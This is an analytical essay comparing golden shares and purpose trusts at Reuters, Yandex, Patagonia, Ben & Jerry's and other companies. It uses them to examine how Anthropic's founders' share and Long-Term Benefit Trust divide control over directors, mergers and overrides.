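China's government uses small stakes in internet companies to influence what they publish. The Communist Party endorsed experiments with "special management shares" in media companies in 2013. The usual stake is 1 per cent, which would ordinarily give an investor almost no power, but the company's articles or an agreement with its owners give the government extra rights.

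Weibo, a social media company, sold 1 per cent of an important subsidiary to a state-backed investor in 2020 for about 10.7 million yuan, roughly $1.5 million. The investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and veto some decisions about content and future fundraising. In 2021 state-backed investors bought 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. They received one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official who had worked for China's internet regulator. Press reports said the government's director would have a say over content and over who was in charge of policing it.

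The subsidiary holds licences for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. TikTok says that the stake was needed for a Chinese news licence and that the government's rights cover only the subsidiary, not TikTok or the rest of ByteDance. Techdirt describes the claim about rights as a partial denial.

It is hard to tell how much the stake itself changed, because Chinese regulators already had enormous power over ByteDance. In 2018, three years before the investment, they ordered the company to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular app for jokes and short videos. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to increase the company's content-checking staff from 6,000 to 10,000. A board seat lets an official hear about plans earlier and object before a product appears. But one director out of three can be outvoted, and managers probably listen to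 this one mainly because the regulator can close their apps.

China's golden shares are the most worrying precedent for an AI company, because a chatbot's answers are also a kind of published content. A government-appointed director might get the company to censor its model just by asking at a board meeting how the model describes the president.

### Do government shares cause stagnation?

R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, argued in August 2026 that government ownership of technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". It calls government stakes "golden shares", but the three cases it describes in detail all involved ordinary stakes, which had to be large to give governments much influence.

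The German government kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after it began selling the company in 1996. R Street blames this stake for Germany's slow adoption of broadband, arguing that state backing gave the company less reason to replace its old copper network. It contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where broadband spread faster. But state ownership cannot explain the difference, because the Swedish state was the largest shareholder in Telia, Sweden's main telephone company, and the Norwegian state owned most of Telenor, Norway's.

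Airbus is a mixed case, as R Street acknowledges. European governments created the company to compete with Boeing, and it succeeded. Its A380, a very large passenger jet, was more than two years late, which R Street attributes to the political division of work between countries. When Airbus had to cut jobs, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over whose workers would lose them. Governments did interfere, but large aircraft are often late without interference, and Boeing, which had no government shareholder, delivered its 787 more than three years late.

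The Renault case is closest to a golden share. In 2015 a new French law was going to give double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state, and the carmaker's board proposed a resolution to keep one vote per share. The government spent about $1.3 billion on temporarily raising its stake from 15 to almost 20 per cent, and used the added shares to defeat the resolution. R Street treats this as proof that even a minority stake can lead to political control. Such control is normally expensive, but the holder of a golden share could have won the same vote without spending anything, so a government with one might interfere more often.

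*Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes one study that directly tested how true golden shares affect company performance. The findings suggest that performance suffers when the state keeps some control and investors do not know how it will use it. Oxera also cites a larger literature in which companies tend to do worse when their managers are safe from takeovers, which many European golden shares blocked. But a single direct study is weak support for a general rule, and a share that could dismiss the board would not make managers safe.

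R Street's evidence therefore supports its claim about political interference much better than its claim about stagnation. Its best recent example is Granite City, which it describes as an unprofitable plant that the company wanted to close. The company had announced only that it would stop processing slabs there, and it later restarted a furnace. But politicians overruled a commercial decision within months of getting the power to do so.

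### Regulator and shareholder

R Street's most persuasive objection is that a government with a share in a company may also be its regulator. It can use its regulatory powers to get its way as a shareholder, as China's government can with ByteDance. It can also regulate a company leniently because it partly owns it. In 2007 Germany exempted new telecommunications markets from regulation, which would have protected Deutsche Telekom's new high-speed network from competitors. Two years later, the EU's highest court ruled the exemption unlawful.

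The U.S. Steel arrangement has the same problem. Kimmitt, who exercises the golden share, also heads the agency that investigates whether foreign companies are selling steel in the United States at unfairly low prices. The agency's decisions affect the profits of U.S. Steel and of competitors such as Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. In his order approving the takeover, Trump also reserved the power to issue further orders about the company. So U.S. Steel's managers have reasons beyond the charter to cooperate with the government, and competitors have reason to wonder whether they will get equal treatment.

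An AI company would face even more of these pressures. The same government might buy its models, decide whether it could export them, investigate it under competition law and hold a veto over its plans. A president who disliked a chatbot's answers could use any of these powers to threaten the company without mentioning the answers.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of golden shares can answer that governments interfere in important companies anyway. A golden share at least puts some of that interference into a published list of powers, and the Belgian case shows that such a list can come with deadlines, a duty to give reasons and a right of appeal. The U.S. Steel charter also lists the government's powers but offers much less protection against arbitrary use, which defenders could reasonably blame on the drafting.

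Defenders of golden shares can also point out that the British government won commitments from BP that it might not have got otherwise, and that Granite City's workers kept a plant that was winding down. These gains went to particular regions and workers, and the companies bore the cost. Whether that is cronyism or democratic government depends largely on what one thinks companies owe the places where they operate.

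R Street warns that government shareholders would discourage the fast development and tolerance for risk that AI depends on. For people who think AI companies take too many risks, this is an argument for a golden share. Seger and colleagues want public control partly because competition may push companies into rash decisions. An AI company that delays a dangerous model loses money, as a steelmaker does when it delays a new mill, but the AI company's delay may also prevent harm to people outside it. R Street's cases cannot show whether that benefit would justify the cost, because none of them involved a product with comparable risks.

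Most of R Street's evidence concerns governments, and a trust directed by a citizens' committee would avoid some of their conflicts of interest. It would not collect taxes, award contracts or run for re-election, and it would have no regulatory powers to misuse. But it would have less leverage. When Lutnick warned U.S. Steel about Granite City, the company had to consider everything else the administration could do to it. A committee would have only its share, so a company might be more willing to test whether the charter covered its plans.

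## What happened when trusts and foundations held the deciding vote?

The news agency Reuters gave a private body a golden share in 1984, and that body still holds one. The body has no regulatory powers and no stake in the profits, so its record is a fair test of what a committee could achieve with a share alone.

### One share to protect a news agency

In 1941, when many governments were censoring news and spreading propaganda, the owner of Reuters wanted to sell half of the agency to newspaper proprietors. The shareholders signed an "Agreement of Trust" that committed Reuters to integrity, independence and freedom from bias, and stipulated that no single interest should come to dominate it (Thomson Reuters Founders Share Company, 2018).

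The agreement was enough while a few press groups owned all the shares. In 1984 they decided to sell shares to the public, which would have let anyone with enough money buy control, so they created a separate company, Reuters Founders Share Company, to own a single "Founders Share". Its directors are called trustees, although the company is not legally a trust.

When Thomson Corporation (2007) proposed to buy Reuters, it described the two barriers to a takeover in the agency's constitution. If anyone acquired 15 per cent of the shares, Reuters' directors had to order them to sell some, and they could not vote in the meantime. If anyone gained or sought control of 30 per cent of the votes, the trustees could cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any resolution.

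The Founders Share carried overriding votes only during a takeover threat. At other times the trustees could block changes to the clauses that protected the principles, but they could not replace a chief executive who ran a poor newsroom. Investors in an AI company would probably accept a share like this more readily than a permanent majority, but it would not help against a reckless board if nobody was trying to take over the company.

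The 14 to 18 trustees meet at least twice a year. A nomination committee proposes new ones. It includes five sitting trustees, two judges from the European Court of Human Rights, two representatives of the company's board, and representatives of the British, Australian and New Zealand press associations. The result is a board of eminent people. Stephen Toope, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, has been its chairman since the beginning of 2026, according to Thomson Reuters (2026). The judges and press associations make it harder for the trustees to choose their friends, but the public has no part in the process, and the company helps select the people who oversee it.

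For more than twenty years, the trustees' most important act was refusing to relax the 15 per cent limit, which the Founders Share Company says defeated several attacks on Reuters' independence. In its account of this history, the company mentions no occasion when the trustees had to cast the special votes.

### Why the trustees accepted a majority owner

In May 2007 Thomson, a Canadian information company, agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The offer was about 43 per cent above Reuters' share price before news of the talks came out. Woodbridge, the Thomson family's investment company, would own about 53 per cent of the combined business, more than three times the limit. Yet the first of the principles was that Reuters should never pass into the hands of "any one interest, group or faction".

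The Reuters trustees could have stopped Thomson's purchase of the company. Niall FitzGerald, Reuters' chairman, told investors that the deal would not have gone ahead without their agreement (Thomson Reuters, *Thomson-Reuters Conference Call*, 2007). Unions representing Reuters staff in Britain, Canada and the United States wrote to the trustees about the danger of a single controlling shareholder (Fox News, *Thomson to Buy Reuters for $17.2 Billion*). The trustees' chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, answered that the buyers' commitments would protect the Reuters Trust Principles.

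The trustees had respectable reasons for approving the merger. They thought it would help to secure Reuters' finances, and they trusted the Thomson family, which was known for leaving its newspapers editorially independent. They could also cite another of their principles, which calls for every effort to expand the business and keep its leading position. Because their purpose had several parts, the trustees could put growth ahead of dispersed ownership without openly abandoning either. If a trust for an AI company had to promote both safety and "leadership in AI", its committee would have the same freedom.

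In return, Woodbridge promised the trustees that it would use its votes to support the principles and tell them in advance how it would vote on every resolution. If they objected and the two sides could not agree, the dispute would go to binding international arbitration, and the shareholders' meeting would be delayed until the result. Other buyers still faced the old limits. Canadian law required a different mechanism, so if anyone except Woodbridge reached 15 per cent of the Canadian company, everyone else's votes would be multiplied by one million.

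FitzGerald called these protections "even more precise and even more sustainable" than the old ones. They were certainly more precise, but the trustees, who could outvote any owner before the merger, afterwards depended largely on the main owner keeping a contract. Their old powers return only if Woodbridge's holding falls to 35 per cent or the Thomson family loses control of it. According to Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026), Woodbridge held about 71 per cent in April 2026, so it would have to sell more than half of its stake to reach the 35 per cent threshold.

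The trustees have used later reorganisations to improve their position. In 2009 the group was about to leave the London Stock Exchange and cancel the Founders Share in its British company. The Baron's *Reuters trustees to continue after de-listing* (2009) reports that former editor-in-chief Michael Reupke drew attention to the plan amid worries that the trustees would lose their power, and that the serving editor-in-chief replied that they would carry on. The trustees kept their share in the Canadian parent. In 2018 Thomson Reuters sold 55 per cent of its financial data business to funds managed by Blackstone. The trustees supported the sale and gained the right to approve any material transaction involving Reuters News. The data business also agreed to buy news from Reuters for 30 years, and the trustees must approve changes that would reduce the annual fee it pays.

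Reuters still has a strong newsroom, which recently won a Pulitzer Prize for reporting on the fentanyl trade. It is hard to know how much the share contributed to this, because the family that owns the company says it holds the same principles. The arbitration clause will matter most if an owner openly tries to slant the news, which none has done yet.

The principles work less well outside the newsroom. Thomson Reuters now earns most of its money from legal, tax and business software, including AI products. According to an investor proposal published by PRI, a network for responsible investment, principles written for news are too weak to deal with AI's risks to human rights. The proposal includes a complaint about CLEAR, investigation software that the company leases to police forces and US immigration authorities. The company has acknowledged, according to the proposal, that the principles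 are unsuitable for this. The trustees have no obvious mandate to ask whether the police should have a product, although they can ask whether it is biased.

### Yandex and the Public Interest Foundation

Yandex, the Russian search company, is the closest precedent in a technology company. Its parent company was Dutch, its shares traded in New York, and American funds owned much of its stock. Its founder, Arkady Volozh, had about 49 per cent of the votes. *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share* (Aris 2019) explains that Volozh's extra votes would have disappeared if he died, giving control to the other shareholders, most of them foreign. Sberbank, a state-owned bank, had held a golden share since 2009, but could use it only to block anyone from acquiring a stake of more than 25 per cent.

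In 2019 a member of the Russian parliament introduced a bill to limit foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20 per cent. Yandex's share price fell, and the company proposed a compromise. Sberbank would sell the golden share for one euro to a new non-profit, the Public Interest Foundation, with wider powers but no claim on profits. Shareholders approved the plan that December.

The foundation's board had 11 members. Five came from universities, three from other institutions (a business lobby, a management school and the endowment of a Moscow secondary school), and three from Yandex's management. The foundation could:

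- block any person or group from acquiring 10 per cent or more of the votes or economic interests
- nominate two of the 12 directors of Yandex
- veto transfers of important intellectual property, and of Russian users' personal data to foreigners
- veto changes to the company's rules on protecting that data, and agreements with foreign states
- temporarily replace the head of the Russian business in exceptional cases, for example if the board's decisions threatened national security

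Most of these are the powers of a veto share. The last is unusual because it let the foundation remove a manager without first replacing the board. Meduza's *So we aren’t shaken*, which attributes the detail to the news outlet RBC, adds that the manager had to be reinstated once the problem was "corrected". An AI company could adopt a similar power for emergencies. A committee that believed the chief executive was hiding a dangerous test result could suspend that person for a month while it investigated, without taking over the company.

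The newspaper Vedomosti, as cited by Meduza, reported that Yandex had negotiated the foundation's design in detail with Vladimir Putin's administration, and that the administration would select the academic candidates. That would give the Kremlin influence over five of the 11 seats, one short of a majority, in a foundation that looked on paper like a civil society body. The foundation's first two choices for Yandex's board were the vice-rector of a presidential academy and the head of a state bank's investment arm. After Yandex announced the plan, the foreign ownership bill's author said he would withdraw it for revision.

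Volozh told staff that the plan had to satisfy "three sides": management, foreign investors and the national interest. Investors seem to have been satisfied, since the shares rose nearly 5 per cent on the Moscow exchange. They were probably relieved to escape something worse. A company may therefore lose little by granting a golden share when the alternative is a hostile law.

### The foundation in wartime

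Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke this compromise. Within four months, all three managers named to the foundation's board had resigned from their posts at Yandex, two of them after the European Union sanctioned them. The foundation's listed powers did not cover news, and the company's news page became its most controversial product because it showed millions of Russians headlines from state-registered media about the invasion, which the state forbade them to call a war.

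The Dutch parent then spent more than a year arranging to leave Russia. In February 2024 it agreed to sell the Russian business for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, to a group that included Yandex's Russian managers and a fund linked to the oil company Lukoil. The whole company had been worth around $30 billion in late 2021. Russian rules required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a discount of at least 50%. The sale closed that July, and the Dutch parent renamed itself Nebius and turned to AI computing.

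This kind of sale involved the assets the foundation existed to protect, but the state decided whether it could happen and at what price. If the foundation objected, it did so in private.

The foundation did not fail at its stated purpose, since Russian users' data stayed in Russia and no foreigner took control. But the state could have achieved much of this through the law. Ordinary Russians gained no say over the company, and a golden share is hard to distinguish from a government-held one when the government selects the people who direct it.

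### Companies with few investors to please

Supporters of purpose trusts often prefer to cite smaller or privately owned companies, where the arrangements have caused less trouble. Thomas found two American companies using the veto-share model in 2022: Ziel, which makes clothing on demand to avoid waste, and Creative Action Network, which sells artists' designs in support of causes. The Purpose Foundation, a Swiss body created in 2015, holds veto shares in such companies as an outside party.

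Investors in these companies have no ordinary votes, but a merger, a public offering or a change to the charter may require their consent. The company can typically buy them out at a fixed multiple of what they paid. Suppose the multiple is five, and the company earns $1 million a year after tax and spends 30 per cent of it on buying back shares. It would owe $5 million to an investor who put in $1 million, and would need almost 17 years to pay it.

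Few venture capitalists would find this attractive. Ziel's founder, Marleen Vogelaar, reported spending a lot of time and energy finding investors who would accept the structure, because many did not want to give up their votes and worried about their returns. Thomas also warns that the veto share stops investors from diverting a company from its mission but doesn't make its managers pursue that mission. He proposes writing measurable social targets into the company's founding documents and letting investors intervene when managers miss them. Similarly, a committee holding a golden share for the public might have only vetoes until an AI company missed a published safety target, and a majority of votes after that.

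Patagonia, an outdoor clothing company worth about $3 billion, is the most famous case. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all of the voting shares, 2 per cent of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98 per cent went to the Holdfast Collective, a non-profit group that spends the company's dividends on environmental causes. The trust has complete control because it elects the board and must approve changes to the charter. But the family and its advisers guide the trust, so the gift did not change who was in charge, and the arrangement has yet to be tested without them.

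Organically Grown Company, the Oregon produce distributor whose trust helped inspire that state's statute, comes closer to public control. In 2018 it began to transfer ownership from its farmers and employees to a perpetual purpose trust, using loans and investments that carried no control. A committee with places for growers, employees, customers, investors and community groups oversees the trust. It is the closest existing parallel to the stakeholder committee that Seger and colleagues suggested. But its constituencies are small and easy to identify, and most of them do business with the company, so the trust doesn't have to decide whether people on other continents should have a vote.

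None of these companies has had to raise billions of dollars from outsiders, as a leading AI company must do to pay for chips and data centres. Chouinard could give away the votes in Patagonia because no investor had a claim on them, but a founder who has already sold most of a company cannot do the same.

Repeated fundraising is a greater danger to a trust than a single large investment, because every round gives investors another chance to ask for the trust's powers to be weakened. If a trust has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its powers intact in each round, its chance of keeping them intact through seven rounds is about 48 per cent. Patagonia's trust might never face such a round. The smaller cases show that the legal structure works and that a business can operate normally under it, but they are poor evidence about whether a trust could resist investors who could refuse to pay for the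 next data centre.

### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, the founders wanted to protect its social activism. The sale agreements created an independent board, most of whose members choose their own successors. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. Unilever also owned all the shares with ordinary voting power, so the independent directors had contractual rights but could not outvote it.

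This division lasted for two decades, partly because the activism was good for the brand. Then in July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Investors and American states with laws against boycotts of Israel pressured Unilever. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, who could keep selling the ice cream there under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

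The independent board argued that the sale violated its authority over the mission, while Unilever maintained that it was an operational matter. Both descriptions are fair, because deciding where to sell a product is both a moral and a commercial decision. An AI company would have the same argument every time it wanted to release a model. If a contract gave "safety" to the committee and "operations" to the managers, a judge would have to decide which category a release belonged to.

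The board sued, but in August 2022 a federal judge in New York refused to suspend the sale because the board had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that a court could not put right later. The deal had already closed by then. The two sides settled in December, but the board went back to court in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by blocking its public statements about Gaza. In 2025 it also alleged that Unilever had removed the chief executive over the brand's activism without properly consulting the board. Unilever denied wrongdoing.

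In 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum. That December, Magnum limited members of Ben & Jerry's independent board to nine years of service, which forced out the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Magnum thereby changed the rules on who could direct a lawsuit in which it was the opposing party. It presented the limit as good governance, which term limits often are.

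The contract was still useful because it gave the Ben & Jerry's board standing to sue Unilever, a company hundreds of times larger, and led to a settlement. But the board had to persuade a court to undo decisions that Unilever had already carried out. The Reuters trustees also depend on a contract with a majority owner, but theirs is better in one respect because a disputed shareholders' vote cannot take place until an arbitrator has ruled. A committee that had to rely on a contract with an AI company should ask for the same rule for disputed model releases.

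### The cases side by side

These holders had the most influence when someone needed their consent to complete a deal. Thomson could not buy Reuters without the trustees' consent, so the trustees could bargain for new rights. Unilever could act without the consent of Ben & Jerry's board and defend itself afterwards. The holders also did best when they agreed with the people who had money or political power. At these companies, no trust or foundation repeatedly forced large outside investors to give up profits and still kept its powers.

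| Company | Holder | Power | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | A company run by eminent trustees | Overriding votes during a takeover threat; vetoes over changes to its protections | Refused to relax the 15 per cent limit until 2007, then accepted a majority owner | The newsroom has kept its reputation; one family controls the group |
| Yandex | A foundation with members from universities, other institutions and management | Vetoes over large holdings, data and intellectual property; two board nominees; temporary removal of the Russian head | No public veto during the war or the sale | Russian buyers acquired the business on terms that the state set |
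| Ziel and Creative Action Network | An outside foundation | Veto over a sale or a change of mission | No reported conflict | The mission has legal protection, but Ziel struggled to find investors |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust guided by the founding family | All the votes | Elects the board | The founders' aims and control continue |
| Organically Grown | A purpose trust with a stakeholder committee | Control of the company through the trust | Oversees a business without a dominant outside investor | Stakeholders gained a formal role |
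| Ben & Jerry's | No separate holder; an independent board has contractual rights | Authority over the social mission, without a majority of votes | Sued its parent in 2022 and 2024 | One settlement; the parent sold the Israeli business and later changed the board's rules |

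## How does Anthropic's trust work, and who can overrule it?

Anthropic has raised far more outside money than Patagonia or Ziel needed, but a purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), still has the right to choose most of its directors. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a golden share. The trust's share and the golden share control different decisions, and the trust's independence depends largely on what happens when their holders disagree.

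### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that the company filed that October, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
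| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T | The LTBT, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

The Class F share is a golden share with a floating majority, so Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing new stock. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists the seven people who control it: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can settle a general shareholder vote. Ben Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of the founders' company. Anthropic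 responded that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote but own roughly 10 per cent of the company. The ownership figure is calculated from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company. Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which would leave the seven with about 2 per cent of the company and the same share of the vote.

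A founder can give away up to 98 per cent of their present holdings and still have a say over the Class F share. The share disappears only when fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. If three remained, two of them would be a majority and could decide Anthropic's general shareholder votes, even if each had kept only 2 per cent of their present holdings and they owned less than a thousandth of Anthropic between them.

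If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors would decide the matter. This will rarely happen on a yes-or-no question while all seven founders vote, because seven people cannot tie. It could happen more often after one of them leaves.

The trust's Class T share is a golden share that votes only on electing directors. This power is narrower than the founders' but in some ways more important. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the founders' and the trust's powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders can win any general vote of shareholders, but the trust's directors can outvote the founders' directors if the board splits.

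Employees' Class E shares were the least understood part of the plan before the filing. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that the shares would break ties on some corporate issues. Employees lose them if they go to work for a rival, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Popular AI says the shares vote on "specified protections", which suggests that they are meant to let employees guard parts of the structure rather than help run the company.

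Anthropic's largest business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold Class N shares, which have no votes on its affairs. If they sell these shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. Anthropic has also put the block of 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Because these shares have no votes, the fund will not give anyone a say over the company, though it may give the public some of the company's wealth.

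The partners can also apply pressure through the terms of their funding. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo, and further money from Amazon depends on milestones. A board that delayed a profitable model for safety reasons could therefore lose funding without either partner casting a vote, and a golden share could not protect the company from those contract terms.

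### From one seat to a majority

The trust is three years older than the founders' share. Anthropic created Class T in 2023, when it closed its Series C funding round. The trustees could at first choose one of the five directors, then two, then three. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, each increase depended on time passing or on the company raising enough money. This gave investors some time to get used to the trust and meant that successful fundraising would strengthen the trust instead of weakening it.

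*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of one of the company's earlier charters, dates the last step to November 2024. The trustees took much longer to use their new right. They had appointed Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024, and appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined the board in early 2026. The trust's directors first outnumbered the others, by four to three, in April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

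That majority lasted about a month. Kreps resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October, when the pseudonymous blogger loops examined the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). The board then had three directors from the trust and three others: the two Amodeis, elected by common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi, elected by preferred shareholders, who were mostly investors. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so his side would have won if the board had split along those lines on whether to release a model.

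The trustees may have had good reasons for not filling the seat quickly, since the right person for an AI company's board is hard to find and may have conflicts of interest. But a trust with a right to a majority can lose control of the board by filling seats too slowly. A committee of the public, which might meet only a few times a year, would be even more likely to leave a seat empty. Its charter could let the trust's other directors cast the missing director's vote until a replacement arrived.

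### The trustees

The trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic says the trustees consult the company when they choose their successors. Trustees can have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the others with power over it (the founders, employees and investors) all stand to gain if the share price rises.

Four of the seats were filled as of the October filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security, joined in October, weeks before the listing.

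Shah is the only one of the original five trustees who remains. The others included Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, who had worked on risks from advanced technology. Anthropic later announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, but he was no longer a trustee by October 2026. Frequent changes make it harder for a company to win over the trustees one by one, but they also leave the trustees with little experience of a company whose managers have mostly been there since it began.

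Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The backgrounds of the people involved support this. Anthropic describes AI safety as one of the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of the four trustees made a career in it, and neither did the directors Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. In early October the only AI researcher on the board was Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the other directors were supposed to supervise.

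A defender could reply that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and that Bernanke probably knows more than most AI researchers about running an institution under political pressure. Trustees and directors can also hire technical advisers, but they would need to know when to ask for advice and whom to trust if an adviser contradicted Amodei. Having at least one director or trustee with a background in AI safety would make those judgments easier.

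### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees came to believe that Amodei was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to persuade their directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people more likely to do so.

The founders' 50.1 per cent would not count at this stage, because the board makes the decision. If all four of the trust's seats on the seven-member board were filled, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei even if the other three objected. If one of those four seats were empty, the same split would produce a three-to-three tie, and Amodei would stay because a tied motion does not pass.

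If the board did dismiss him, the founders could keep him on as a director, because they control the election of the directors the trust does not choose. They might also refuse to work for his successor. Several of the seven founders have important roles in the company, and employees might follow them out, so the trust's directors would have to consider how many departures the company could withstand. Anyone trying to reverse the decision by legal means would have to challenge the trust itself.

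The founders could not dismiss a chief executive on their own either. If Amodei fell out with the other six founders, they would have the votes to remove him as a director at a shareholders' meeting. To remove him as chief executive, they would need at least one of the trust's directors to join the other three directors.

### Selling the company

The trust's four directors and the founders could each block a merger. If the founders wanted to sell Anthropic to a larger technology company, the trust's directors could refuse to sign the agreement. If the trust's directors wanted to sell and the founders did not, the founders would defeat the merger at the shareholders' meeting with their Class F votes.

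Public investors could neither force a sale nor prevent one. If they all voted against a merger that the founders supported, it would still pass by 50.1 to 49.9 per cent. A hostile bidder who bought every Class A share on the market would still lose every contested vote. This is better protection against an unwanted buyer than Jaguar or Britoil had, and it has no fixed expiry date.

The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some major actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a majority of the company's shares and the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice of a model transfer may be more useful, because an AI company could hand over its most valuable asset through a licence or partnership without a shareholder vote.

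The LTBT's right to notice is weaker than the Reuters trustees' right to withhold consent. The LTBT cannot veto the transfer of a model. It can only ask its directors to vote against the transfer or appoint others who will. That works if the notice comes weeks ahead and the trust's seats are full. If the notice came two days ahead, while a seat was empty, the trustees might be able to object but not prevent the transfer.

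### Changing the trust's powers

Someone could try to change either of two documents. The first is the company's charter, which gives the Class T share its votes. The trust's directors could refuse to propose an amendment, and the trustees could use their class vote to block one that harmed their share. The founders can defeat any charter amendment with their 50.1 per cent, but they cannot use those votes to take away the trust's powers without its consent.

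The second document, the trust agreement, sets out what the trustees may do with their share and who may change those rules. Even if the charter fully protects the Class T share, an amendment to the trust agreement can give the trustees new instructions or replace them. The company has always reserved a way to do this. Under the "failsafe" provisions it described in 2023, overruling the trustees was to require a larger majority of stockholders as the trust gained board seats.

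Accounts of the trust from before the listing often say a change needed 85 per cent of voting power, a figure from a charter that Anthropic has since replaced. Under that charter, as *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes it, one way to approve a change until November 2025 required, among other things, separate majorities of the founders' voting stock and of the Series A shares, which belonged to early investors. The thresholds rose after that date, and one option was approval by 85 per cent of all voting power. Amendments that modified the trust also required 75 per cent of the board, so any two directors could have blocked them on a board of five or seven.

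By October 2026 the charter no longer let shareholders use the 85 per cent rule to override the trust. loops found no other clause in the current version that let them do so. The charter allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the trust and supermajorities of several other share classes agreed. loops concluded that any power to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic published that agreement less than three weeks later, as an exhibit to the prospectus.

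Mowshowitz read the filing closely and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits what is known of Class E, whose holders vote on very little except protections of this kind. It also explains why the class excludes the co-founders, who would otherwise vote in both of the groups that must agree.

If Mowshowitz is right, the rule has changed considerably. If Anthropic had applied an 85 per cent threshold to the general vote after the listing, the founders would have needed about 70 per cent of the Class A votes as well as their own 50.1 per cent, which would have meant winning over many outside investors. Under the rule he describes, they have to win over their own staff instead.

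This has one clear advantage for safety. Investors who wanted faster growth could not remove the trust, even if they all agreed, without persuading the founders and the employees. The founders could not remove it alone either. Employees might well refuse to help, because many joined Anthropic for its stated mission and they would know more than any outsider about what the trustees objected to.

But employees are not neutral, because many own stock in the company and the founders are their managers. If the trust's directors delayed a model and the share price fell by half, employees would lose money just as the founders asked for their votes. The size of the required majority therefore matters a great deal, since the founders would find it much easier to win a bare majority of those who vote than, say, three-quarters of all eligible employees.

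The trustees might also avoid using their own power if they expected to be overruled, so the override, like the threatened veto at Granite City, could work without anybody using it.

### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic argues that an ordinary board answers too much to investors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it says it wanted to make directors accountable for balancing investors' interests against its public purpose at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The trust gives people with no money at stake the power to replace directors who strike that balance badly.

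Anthropic gives a simpler reason for the founders' share: it believes its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors often accept this kind of argument. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

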